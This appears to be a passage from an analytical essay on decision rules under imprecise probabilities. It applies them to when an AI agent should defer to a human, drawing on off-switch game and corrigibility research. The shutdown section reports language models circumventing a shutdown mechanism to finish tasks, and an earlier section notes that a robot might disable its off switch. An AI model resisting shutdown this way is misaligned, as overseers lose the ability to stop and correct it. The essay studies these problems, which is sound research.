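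These thresholds depend on how much the agent knows. If p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, Gamma-maximin would require deferral as soon as d exceeded 0.1. An agent that is less sure of the fault will therefore defer to a less helpful engineer, which seems sensible. The other three rules would not require deferral until d exceeded 0.9, so the less the agent knows, the more helpful the engineer must be before these rules require it to ask. If the agent knew nothing about p, they would still permit either repair when asking was worth 0.99. A developer who wants an agent to always ask when it is most uncertain would need to add a further rule to any of these three.

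By contrast, the gap between E-admissibility and maximality depends on whether the agent knows which repair is better. If p is between 0.6 and 0.8, repair A is better than repair B for every value of p in that range, and both rules permit deferral once it is worth at least 0.6.

Maximality and interval dominance share a column in the table because they always agree about a pair of options when one of them has a fixed value. Suppose deferral is worth d under every distribution. Under both rules, deferral beats a repair exactly when d is above the repair's upper expectation, and the repair beats deferral exactly when its lower expectation is above d. The rules can disagree only when the values of both options vary with p, so they can disagree if the agent is unsure how accurate the engineer is.

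### Tossing a coin instead of asking

Suppose the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between the repairs. The coin picks the right repair half the time whichever fault is present, so it is worth 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5 at every p. If deferral is worth less than 0.5, tossing the coin is better than deferring under every distribution, and all four rules forbid deferral. At d = 0.4, Gamma-maximin now requires the coin toss. If deferral is worth more than 0.5, the coin does not affect whether the agent may or must defer.

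If asking is worth only 0.4, this is hard to fault, because the engineer's help is worth less than a guess once the drawbacks of getting it are subtracted. Someone who still thinks the agent should ask probably thinks d leaves something out, such as the engineer's responsibility for the machine or what the agent could learn from the answer, and in that case the better response is to correct d.

The coin looks good partly because a wrong repair does no harm in this problem. Suppose instead that a wrong repair damages the machine and has a utility of −1, while asking is still worth 0.4. Each repair is now worth between −0.5 and 0.5, and the coin is worth 0, so asking beats the coin at every p. Asking is also E-admissible, because it is the best option at p = 0.5, where both repairs are worth 0. It failed E-admissibility in the original problem only because a wrong repair did no harm.

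Randomising also requires the agent to stick to the result of the coin toss. If the toss selects repair A and the agent then applies Gamma-maximin again, it will ask the engineer after all, because repair A has a lower expectation of 0.25 and asking the engineer is worth 0.4. An agent that randomises will also treat identical machines differently, and an inspector who asks why it chose a particular repair will learn only the result of a coin toss. That may be acceptable for cheap repairs that the agent can undo. For more consequential acts, randomising is probably more useful as a benchmark. If asking a human scores worse than guessing, the developer should check the numbers before letting the agent guess.

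### Deferral as a fallback

If deferral is no longer one of the options, the agent chooses between the two repairs and asks the engineer only if its rule permits both. With p between 0.25 and 0.75, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all permit both, so the agent asks. Gamma-maximin also permits both, but only because the range is symmetrical. If p could be as high as 0.76, the lower expectation of repair B would drop to 0.24, and the agent would carry out repair A without asking. Gamma-maximin ranks every option, so an agent using it asks only when the two repairs tie exactly.

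The other rules trigger deferral more often the more permissive they are, since a larger choice set is more likely to contain at least two options. Interval dominance permits everything that maximality permits, so it makes the agent ask at least as often, and sometimes unnecessarily. Suppose p is between 0.6 and 0.8, which rules out repair B, and the agent can do repair A with either a new part or a worn one. The worn part makes the repair worth 0.02 less at every p. Repair A is then worth 0.60 to 0.80 with the new part and 0.58 to 0.78 with the worn one. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both and the agent calls the engineer. Maximality permits only the new part, because it is better at every p, so the agent uses it without calling.

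With a finite menu, maximality and E-admissibility trigger the fallback in exactly the same cases. Suppose only one option is E-admissible. Under every distribution in the credal set, some option has the highest expected utility, and any such option is E-admissible. The single E-admissible option must therefore beat every rival under every distribution, so it is also the only maximal option. The two rules differ only in which options they give the human. In the biased-coin problem, only maximality would put option 5 on the human's list.

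A language model follows a similar design if it withholds its answer when several candidates remain. Nobody has to work out what deferral is worth, which is both the design's appeal and its main weakness. Suppose the engineer is two days away and asking is worth only 0.1. The agent still cannot decide between the repairs, so it asks, and gets less than either repair would have been worth at any p in the range.

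Adding deferral to the menu does not solve this if the agent still defers whenever the rule permits more than one option. At d = 0.1, every rule excludes deferral but permits both repairs, so the agent defers anyway. The same happens under E-admissibility at d = 0.4. Adding deferral can also create the indecision that triggers it. If p is between 0.6 and 0.8 and the two repairs are the only options, maximality selects repair A. If the agent can also defer to an engineer, and doing so is worth 0.7, maximality permits both repair A and deferral, so the agent defers.

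The fallback would work better if the agent asked only when its rule permits deferral at the engineer's actual price. A maximality agent that defers whenever its rule permits has the same deferral policy as a Gamma-maximin agent, because both rules permit an option with the fixed value d as long as no other option has a lower expectation above d. Interval dominance gives the same result. An E-admissibility agent would ask less often, starting at 0.5 in the original problem.

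### Picking an option, and Levi's security test

An agent that does not automatically ask when its rule permits several options still has to choose one, and it could do so at random. At d = 0.4, maximality permits deferral and both repairs, and choosing among the three with equal chances has an expected value of (p + 1 − p + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.47, at every p. That is better than always asking, but the agent asks a third of the time only because deferral is one of three permitted options. If it could do repair A with either of two equally good brands of part and counted these as separate options, it would ask only a quarter of the time, even though the fault and the engineer were the same.

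An agent that always takes the first permitted option on a fixed list is more predictable than one that picks arbitrarily, but whoever writes the list then decides how often the agent defers. In a trained system, an "arbitrary" pick may just reflect habits produced by training. Picks that are harmless individually can also add up to a loss when the agent makes several related decisions.

Levi's second step is more principled. Among the E-admissible options, the agent picks the most secure, which here means the one with the highest lower expectation. At d = 0.4, deferral fails the first step, so its security doesn't count, and the two repairs tie at 0.25. For d from 0.5 to 0.75, all three options pass the first step, and deferral wins the second. Levi's procedure therefore forbids deferral when d is below 0.5 and requires it when d is 0.5 or higher. E-admissibility alone would leave the choice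 open for d from 0.5 to 0.75.

This is a sensible threshold if the agent can toss a coin, since tossing it is also worth 0.5. Without a coin, the threshold is harder to defend, because at d = 0.45 the agent has to choose a repair that may be worth only 0.25, even though deferring to the engineer would give it 0.45 for certain.

If the agent can choose any mixture, Levi's procedure and Gamma-maximin make the same recommendation. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a mixture with the highest lower expectation is best under at least one distribution in a closed convex credal set, so it is E-admissible and Levi's security comparison selects it. In the maintenance problem, both procedures recommend the coin below 0.5 and the engineer above it. This agreement also removes the flaw that Seidenfeld found in Levi's procedure, because Gamma-maximin ranks all the mixtures.

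### Capping the number of options

Asking a human to choose from 40 permitted repairs may not help much. In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) propose rules that return at most k options, where k reflects how many a person can realistically examine. They base these rules on regret, which is the most the agent could lose in expectation, under any distribution in the credal set, by keeping one option instead of another.

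In the maintenance problem with d = 0.4, an agent that keeps only repair A could lose up to 0.5 by missing repair B, when p = 0.25. An agent that keeps only deferral could lose at most 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35, so with a cap of one option the rule returns deferral. With a cap of two, an agent that leaves out deferral could lose at most 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, while one that leaves out a repair could lose up to 0.35, so the rule returns the two repairs. Because the best single option is not part of the best pair, the agent cannot build a shortlist by starting with the best option and adding the next best.

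With a cap of one, the rule returns deferral once d is above 0.25, as Gamma-maximin does. With a cap of two, it leaves deferral out if d is below 0.5. If d is between 0.5 and 0.75, it returns deferral and one of the two repairs, chosen at random because both pair equally well with deferral.

With longer menus, it matters when the agent chooses from the shortlist. Nakharutai and colleagues imagine an opponent who takes one of the omitted options. In their minimax version, the agent commits to a shortlisted option before the opponent moves. In their maximin version, the agent sees the opponent's option first and can answer with whichever shortlisted option does best against it. Both versions always shortlist at least one maximal option, so if the shortlist is capped at one option, that option is maximal. With larger caps, they may also include options that maximality would rule out.

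Nakharutai and colleagues tested this on 500 random problems, each with 20 options, of which six were maximal. With a cap of six, the maximin shortlist contained only maximal options in every problem, while the minimax shortlist did so in 44% of them. The maximin shortlist is much harder to compute. Its central step is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, whereas the minimax shortlist takes time that grows only polynomially with the number of options. Nakharutai and colleagues recommend maximin when it can be computed in a reasonable time, which should be possible if the cap is small.

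The two versions can also give a human different shortlists. In one example, a classifier has to decide which of three labels apply to an item, and all eight combinations are maximal. With a cap of two combinations, the minimax version returns "only the first label" and "only the second and third", which disagree on all three labels. The maximin version returns "only the first label" and "the first and third". These differ only on the third label, whose probability could be from 10% to 70%, the widest range of the three. The maximin pair seems more useful to a person with limited time, because it shows them that the third label most needs checking. But it would be a poor shortlist if the classifier had the first label wrong.

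### Does maximality permit too much?

Maximality came under sustained criticism in 2026, in a debate about how to do good over the very long term. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni defends using sets of probabilities for such questions, with maximality as the natural decision rule. One of his examples is whether working towards a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. There are many considerations on both sides, and someone may find no good reason to weigh them in one particular way. Maximality then permits them either to support the pause or not. He accepts that the rule permits a very wide variety of actions if the goal is to benefit everyone impartially, including people in the far future.

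Critics responded during *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held from 17 to 23 August. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) includes the judges' comments on the winning essays. One winner, Magnus Vinding, objected that a single distribution that ranks the options differently can turn a clear preference into no preference.

The maintenance agent can run into this problem too. Suppose its only options are repair A and asking an engineer, which is worth 0.4, and p is between 0.39 and 0.99. The repair could be better than asking by as much as 0.59 or worse by at most 0.01, but maximality still permits asking. If the bottom of the range rises to 0.41, maximality forbids asking. DiGiovanni concedes that the boundaries of a credal set may be vague, so the agent may have no good grounds for choosing between 0.39 and 0.41.

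In that case, the single distribution that disagrees with the rest at least leaves the agent free to ask. Such a distribution can also leave the agent free to act, so a permissive rule is not necessarily cautious. For example, if p is between 0.01 and 0.41, maximality permits the repair even though it could be worse than asking by 0.39 and better by only 0.01.

Vinding proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. When p is between 0.39 and 0.99, the repair has a midpoint of 0.69 and a half-width of 0.30, so repairing is preferable to asking to degree (0.69 − 0.40) / 0.30, or about 0.97. When p is between 0.01 and 0.41, asking is preferable to degree 0.95. These scores match most people's sense of the two cases. With only two states, however, the midpoint of an option's range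 is its expected utility at the middle value of p. The formula therefore always ranks higher the option that an agent with that single probability would choose, and the width of the range affects only the strength of the preference.

The judges had other doubts. Andreas Mogensen pointed out that maximality concerns whether one option should be weakly preferred to another, which is a yes-or-no question, and he found it unclear how degrees would fit. Jesse Clifton objected that the midpoint formula violates independence. He favored taking the midpoint of the differences between two options, although this can produce cyclic preferences. He also thought that the boundaries of real credal sets are so fuzzy that even a graded rule would often give no verdict.

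Another complaint is that maximality uses only the extremes of the set. This is true, since adding the points between them never changes which options it permits. In *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, a participant considers a forecaster who gives a range of 10% to 40%. With no view about which end is more likely, the participant would weigh the two equally and use 25%. Another participant replies that this is an objection to imprecise probabilities, not to maximality as a way of acting on them.

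That reply seems right about the forecast, since anyone willing to average the two ends has a single probability and needs no special rule. DiGiovanni adds that refusing to settle on a best guess preserves the information that the agent lacks sufficient reason to commit to one. An agent would also need evidence beyond the credal set itself to conclude that the middle of the set is more plausible than its edges.

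A narrower version of the complaint still holds, however, because E-admissibility does depend on which probabilities lie between the set's extremes. If asking is worth 0.6, E-admissibility permits it when p could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, but forbids it when p must be one of those two values. Maximality permits asking in both situations. Gamma-maximin and interval dominance also treat the two situations alike, so this insensitivity is not specific to maximality.

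DiGiovanni's main defence is that the permissiveness comes from the enormous scope of impartial consequentialism, not from the rule. This defence is weak for a maintenance agent, because its goal is modest. If maximality permits every option there, either the credal set is too wide or the rule is too weak. His other suggestion applies better to this case. He argues that when expected consequences do not settle a choice, the agent can choose among the permitted options on other grounds, such as moral duties. A standing instruction to consult the engineer responsible for the machine could be such a ground. It would give the agent a reason to defer that does not depend on the engineer being more accurate, though only where maximality permits deferral.

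Elliott Thornley, who won the competition, showed how to narrow the choice while keeping the credal set. According to Clifton's summary in Aldred and Tremlett, Thornley would exclude options that are not best under any distribution, since some mixture beats each of them, and then choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one. For the maintenance agent at d = 0.4, this means carrying out one of the repairs. Clifton called this support "very thin", because an option that is uniquely best under one distribution may be terrible under another. Repair A is uniquely best at p = 0.75, but at p = 0.25 it is worth only a third as much as repair B. Clifton would be reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible moral views, and he doubted that someone with imprecise probabilities has to prefer randomising.

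## When asking a human is worth more than acting

So far, asking the engineer has had a fixed value, d. In a model called the off-switch game, that value depends instead on the human's judgment and on how often the agent's plan needs correcting.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose utility for her, U, could be positive or negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

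A rational human who knows the action's value, U, allows it only if U is at least 0. Waiting yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the action is worth either 1 or −1 and the robot is 80% confident it is good. Acting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while waiting is worth 0.8, because the human stops the action in the 20% of cases where it is bad. A robot that is 99% confident gains only 0.01 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never has negative value, an argument that the philosopher Sven Neth has criticised.

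Waiting can be better than both acting and switching off only if the human's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of the two, so it could never beat the better one.

Most humans fall somewhere between these extremes. A robot that is certain about U should wait only if the human is perfectly rational, since all she can add is mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. For less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human rarely errs when a lot is at stake, and that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

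σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π(U) is the chance that she allows an action of utility U, π′ is how steeply that chance rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The second term is what the robot would lose if her overruling had nothing to do with U. The first is what it gains because she responds to U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

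In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the robot's goals and on what else it can learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the robot must already be trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has other sources of information about U, it may do better to disable the switch, learn more, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such sources as a third condition for deference, after well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

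### Comparing accuracies

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows, without assuming the bell curve, that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average utility when it is good and when it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

A simpler version needs three. An action is worth 1 if it is good, which has probability p, and −1 if it is bad. A human judges it correctly with probability q, whether or not it is good, and asking her costs c. The agent can act, abstain or defer. Deferring gains 1 if the action is good and she allows it, and loses 1 if the action is bad and she allows it anyway. Its expected utility is therefore

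pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) − c = p + q − 1 − c.

Acting is worth 2p − 1 and abstaining is worth 0. Subtracting each from the value of deferring shows that deferring beats acting when q − c is above p, and beats abstaining when q − c is above 1 − p. An agent that always acts is right with probability p, and one that always abstains is right with probability 1 − p, so the agent should defer if the human's accuracy, minus the cost of asking, is higher than both.

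The formula also holds if the human is better at judging good actions than bad ones, as long as q is her overall accuracy. Blocking a good action and allowing a bad one each lower the payoff by 1, so it does not matter which mistake she makes. Convex credal sets cannot represent independence, but that limitation does not matter here because only the overall values of p and q affect the result. If a bad action did much more harm than a good one did good, however, the agent would need to know her error rates on good and bad actions separately.

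The cost c may have several parts. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the cost of asking from the cost of oversight, which arises only if the human checks the action instead of trusting the AI. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses how to allocate oversight when human capacity is limited. c should then also include the value of whatever else the human could have been checking.

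### What each rule requires when p and q are uncertain

Suppose p is between 0.4 and 0.8, c is 0.05, and any value of p can occur with any value of q. The table compares a reliable human with one whose accuracy might be much lower.

| Option | Expected utility | Range if q is 0.90 to 0.95 | Range if q is 0.70 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2p − 1 | −0.20 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 0.60 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
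| Defer | p + q − 1.05 | 0.25 to 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.70 |

With the reliable human, q − c is at least 0.85, which is higher than any possible value of p or 1 − p. Deferring is therefore best under every distribution, so Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all require it. Interval dominance rules out abstaining but still permits acting, because acting could be worth 0.60 at one value of p, while deferring could be worth only 0.25 at another.

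If q could be as low as 0.70, Gamma-maximin still requires deferral, since deferring has the highest lower expectation of the three options, 0.05. But at p = 0.8 and q = 0.70, acting is worth 0.60 and deferring only 0.45. Because acting is best under that distribution, E-admissibility and maximality now permit it alongside deferring, though both still rule out abstaining.

In general, let p range from p₁ to p₂ and q from q₁ to q₂:

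| Rule | Requires deferral if | Permits deferral if |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | q₁ − c is above p₁ and 1 − p₁ | q₁ − c is at least p₁ and 1 − p₁ |
| E-admissibility | q₁ − c is above p₂ and 1 − p₁ | q₂ − c is at least p and 1 − p, for some p in the range |
| Maximality | q₁ − c is above p₂ and 1 − p₁ | q₂ − c is at least p₁ and 1 − p₂ |
| Interval dominance | q₁ − c is above 2p₂ − p₁ and 1 − p₁ | q₂ − c is at least 2p₁ − p₂ and 1 − p₂ |

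Maximality requires deferring when the smallest advantage of deferring over acting, q₁ − c − p₂, and the smallest advantage over abstaining, p₁ + q₁ − 1 − c, are both positive. E-admissibility requires deferring in the same cases, as the earlier proof for finite menus implies. Gamma-maximin does not depend on p₂, because acting and deferring both have their worst expected value when p is lowest.

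The condition for interval dominance can be impossible to meet. If p ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, q₁ − c would have to exceed 1.2, but it is at most 1, even when the human is always right and costs nothing to ask. An agent following this rule could therefore act without consulting such a human.

The other three rules, maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin, preserve the off-switch theorem. If the human is rational and asking is free, deferring gives the agent the better of acting and abstaining in every state of the world. When every distribution in a closed credal set assigns positive probability to both the action being good and its being bad, deferring is strictly better than acting or abstaining under all of them, so all three rules require it.

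Gamma-maximin can be too cautious when humans are fallible. Suppose p is between 0.7 and 0.99, q is exactly 0.80, and c is still 0.05. Gamma-maximin requires deferring, which is better than acting by 0.05 at p = 0.7 but worse by 0.24 at p = 0.99. Maximality and E-admissibility allow either choice.

Gamma-maximin can also make an agent abstain when it ought to ask. In the maintenance problem, a wider range for p made the agent readier to defer because the value of deferring was fixed. Here, the value of deferring falls as p falls, while the value of abstaining is fixed. If p could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 and q could be as low as 0.70, the lower expectation of deferring would be −0.15, so the agent would abstain without asking anyone. That may be fine for an optional upgrade, but it could be a serious mistake if a machine is overheating. Widening an agent's credal set to make it consult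 people more could therefore have the opposite effect.

Maximality has the opposite problem, because it can permit asking a human whose answers are useless. If p is between 0.4 and 0.8 and she is right exactly half the time, q − c is 0.45. Asking her is better than acting when p is 0.4 and better than abstaining when p is 0.8, so maximality permits it. But tossing a coin to decide whether to act is just as accurate and saves 0.05. E-admissibility forbids asking her, and so does maximality once the coin toss is an option.

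These results also depend on which combinations of p and q are possible. In the example with the less reliable human, maximality and E-admissibility permit acting only because p could be high while q is low. Suppose instead that unfamiliar machines are hard for both the agent and the human, so that q rises steadily from 0.70 when p is 0.4 to 0.95 when p is 0.8. Then q − c is always above p and 1 − p, and both rules require deferral again. A developer who measures only the separate ranges of p and q would miss that deferral is required.

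### A robot that learns what the human wants

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models where that belief comes from. The human first sends the robot a list of her past choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she preferred. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function, then compares a new option with the status quo. It can implement the new option, do nothing, or defer to her. Her decisions may contain random errors, which are most likely when two options are close in utility.

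Their main proposition covers four cases:

| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Error-prone human | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of her errors and the robot's uncertainty |

If sending messages carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. The same holds in the simpler model: when p is 1, deferring can match acting only if q is 1 and c is 0. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to keep her supervisory role should not penalise the robot for asking questions. Without any penalty, though, the robot would flood her with trivial questions, so it seems better to set the penalty equal to the actual burden of a question.

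The paper describes a robot that does not defer as one that disables its off switch. That is a strong reading, because a maintenance agent that carries out a repair without asking has not necessarily stopped anyone from interrupting it. The propositions are about when a robot has a reason to seek approval, not whether it would resist a shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot used four methods to estimate a human's utilities from 30 error-prone preferences. One method produced only a single best estimate, as a standard neural network would, and the robot never deferred when using it. This result follows from the proposition, so the simulations illustrate it more than they test it. It also applies to single best estimates, not to neural networks in general, since developers can build credal sets around a network's predictions. The other three methods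 represented uncertainty, with varying precision, and led the robot to similar decisions, including some deferrals. All three used ordinary probability distributions, so the experiment supports representing uncertainty but gives no particular support to credal sets.

In one variant, the human cannot distinguish options of nearly equal utility. If the robot defers when two options are this close, the human returns both, and deferral gets two values, one for each option, minus a small penalty for imprecision. The robot can compare options by criterion A, which works like maximality, or criterion B, which works like E-admissibility, with these values replacing expected utilities under different distributions. For an uncertain robot and an error-prone human, Benavoli and colleagues find that deferring is optimal under A if its lower value is at least as high as the values of acting and of doing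 nothing, and under B if its higher value is.

The condition given for A is stricter than maximality needs. Acting and doing nothing each have only one value here, so neither can beat deferral on both of deferral's values if the higher one is at least as good as theirs. Maximality would therefore permit deferral under the same condition as E-admissibility. If deferral's lower value is also at least as good as theirs, both rules are close to requiring deferral.

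### Humans who cannot compare two options

Later that year, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) considered a human with several utility functions. A customer service manager, for example, may care about both the cost of a refund and the company's returns policy. If one option is better for cost and the other for policy, she may be unable to say which is better overall, which makes her preferences incomplete.

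Developers often train language models on pairs of answers and require people to say which is better. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person who has to choose between incomparable options weighs each consideration slightly differently each time. She may then choose a refund on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat this as error, although she has made no mistake. The apparent errors are largest where her values conflict most. If the robot is also certain of its estimate of her utility function, it never defers to her.

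One proposal is to let the human say that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utility functions for her instead of one. Deferring to a rational human is then provably never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better on all her utility functions. This result is weaker than it may seem, because it permits the robot to defer but may also leave it free to act.

The proof also applies only when one of the two options is better on every utility function. Otherwise the result can fail, because under the proof's assumptions the human keeps the status quo whenever the new option is not clearly better. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the new option is 10 points better on cost and 1 point worse on policy. In the second, it is 1 point worse on cost and 10 points better on policy. The human would keep the status quo both times, but acting is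 better by an average of 4.5 points on both cost and policy. When values really conflict, the robot may need to ask her how to resolve the conflict, not just whether to go ahead.

Benavoli and colleagues reply to the criticism that AI agents should use sets of probabilities when they lack the evidence for precise ones. They argue that this criticism confuses how a robot learns with what it learns, because a robot with a precise probability distribution can still learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. They are right. Their approach also differs from proposals to train agents that have incomplete preferences of their own. But their argument does not explain where the robot's initial distribution should come from. In their earlier paper, they assume that both players know this distribution and acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice.

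### Instructions to shut down

The second paper also covers explicit shutdown instructions. It cites a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Benavoli and colleagues want a robot that never blocks a shutdown the human has requested and never causes one she has not. They also want its preferences between tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutting down.

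The third condition means that the robot's total utility is the value of its task plus a separate value for shutting down or staying on. If that separate value is fixed, it always biases the robot toward the same option, and the robot will break one of the first two conditions. The separate value therefore has to depend on what the human asked for. A robot may not learn this dependence from examples of human preferences. If the examples don't record whether the human had requested a shutdown, the robot will learn to favor whichever outcome people preferred more often.

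A developer could instead build in a bonus for following the instruction, but it might not be large enough. Suppose the bonus is 10 and ignoring the instruction lets the robot complete extra tasks worth 3 each. The bonus outweighs three tasks but not four. An infinite bonus would fix this, but every option that earned it would have the same infinite value, so the robot could not choose between them.

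Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the instruction, which is what "non-Archimedean" means in the paper's title.

Real actions rarely have certain effects. If one plan has a 99.99% chance of leaving the switch working and another has 99.98%, a strict ordering favours the first even if it makes the robot useless. Benavoli and colleagues recognise this general problem, noting that a strict rule against killing could prevent a robot from ever driving a car. They argue that shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. They leave how to implement such a utility in a real system to future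 work.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

The models so far include the human's accuracy but not the causes of her mistakes. One cause is that she may not have seen something the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot may then do best by not asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

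In one example, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files on a user's computer. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the question. On average, running it is worth −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. The assistant can raise the expected payoff to 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code.

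This is because the user makes the right decision on both versions with modern code, but the wrong one on both with legacy code. Her overall accuracy of 50% doesn't show this difference, so an agent that estimates q from a human's average record could ask about the wrong cases.

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without losing anything if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, the amount of deferring does not change steadily with what each side knows. In a second example, the user's system could be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The best assistant always asks if she can see only the first digit, but asks about only one of the two types of code if she can see the full version number. Her extra information allows a better joint plan, which happens to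 involve fewer questions. Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less.

Communication can solve the problem if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed. In the first example, an assistant that says which type of code it has can ask every time and get an expected payoff of 2, more than under either of the other plans. Partial communication is less dependable. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single possible message changes the AI's best policy from always asking to almost never asking. A deferring agent therefore has good reason to send its evidence along with the question.

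These results assume that asking is free and that the game lasts one round. Garber and colleagues argue that a designer may want the AI to defer more even when this lowers the payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) follows this approach in an adapted one-round version of their game, and shows that a small set of added utilities is enough to guarantee that the AI accepts correction. It also defines a working off switch as one that ensures the AI ends up off if it waits and the human replies "off".

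## Why some rules refuse free information

An agent that defers often learns something a human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot without some key fact may choose an action that the human knows to be disastrous. For an agent with a single probability distribution, refusing free information never raises expected utility. With a credal set, gamma-maximin sometimes requires an agent to give up utility to stay ignorant, and the other three rules sometimes permit it.

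### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that has one probability distribution, updates it by conditioning, and maximises expected utility. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad*, illustrate the theorem with two urns, X containing ten black marbles and Y containing ten white ones. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

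Without further information, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the agent learns which urn the coin selected, it bets when the urn is X and declines when it is Y, which is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

The general proof compares two sums. Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the things the agent might learn, and let E(a | F) be the expected utility of option a once it has learned F. An agent that decides without learning gets

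max over a of Σ P(F) × E(a | F),

while an agent that learns first gets

Σ P(F) × max over a of E(a | F).

Learning first lets the agent pick a separate option for each finding instead of one option for all of them. The option that was best without learning is still available after every finding, and the agent replaces it only with something at least as good. Learning therefore never lowers expected utility, and it raises it if some finding would lead the agent to a better option.

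Evidence is free in this sense only if learning it leaves the options and their utilities unchanged. A friend may reveal the murderer in *Murder on the Orient Express* without charge, but the novel is then less fun to read, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem also concerns expected utility, so asking was the better policy even if the agent then learns that the urn is Y and loses the prospect of a good bet.

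### How learning can widen a range

Dilation occurs when learning something widens an agent's probability interval, whatever the agent learns. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, explains it with a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. Jack has a coin that the agent knows is fair. Jack knows whether some claim, A, is true, but the agent has no idea. He paints over both sides of the coin so that nobody else can tell which is heads. He then writes "A" on one side and "not A" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and tosses the coin.

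Before the toss, the probability of heads is 0.5 under every distribution in the agent's credal set. Suppose the coin lands with "A" facing up. It has landed heads exactly if A is true, so the probability of heads equals the probability of A, which could be anything between 0 and 1. If "not A" faces up, the probability of heads equals the probability that A is false, which could also be anything between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore foresee that seeing either result will make its precise opinion about heads completely imprecise.

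Updating on the toss is sensible under each distribution. If A has a probability of 0.9, the probability of heads rises to 0.9 when "A" comes up and falls to 0.1 when "not A" does, so the average is still 0.5. If A has a probability of 0.1, these changes are reversed. The probability of heads was therefore the same under every distribution before the toss, but differs between them afterwards. The resulting interval doesn't record whether heads now goes with A or with its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such summaries leave out information in general. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a substantially broader class of theories also allows rational agents to become less opinionated as they learn, so dilation is not just an artefact of credal sets.

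Molinari adds a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails. Its expected value is $5 before the toss. After the toss, it could be anywhere from −$90 to $100, so an agent using Gamma-maximin declines the bet and gets nothing. An agent that foresees this would pay almost $5 to bet without seeing the coin.

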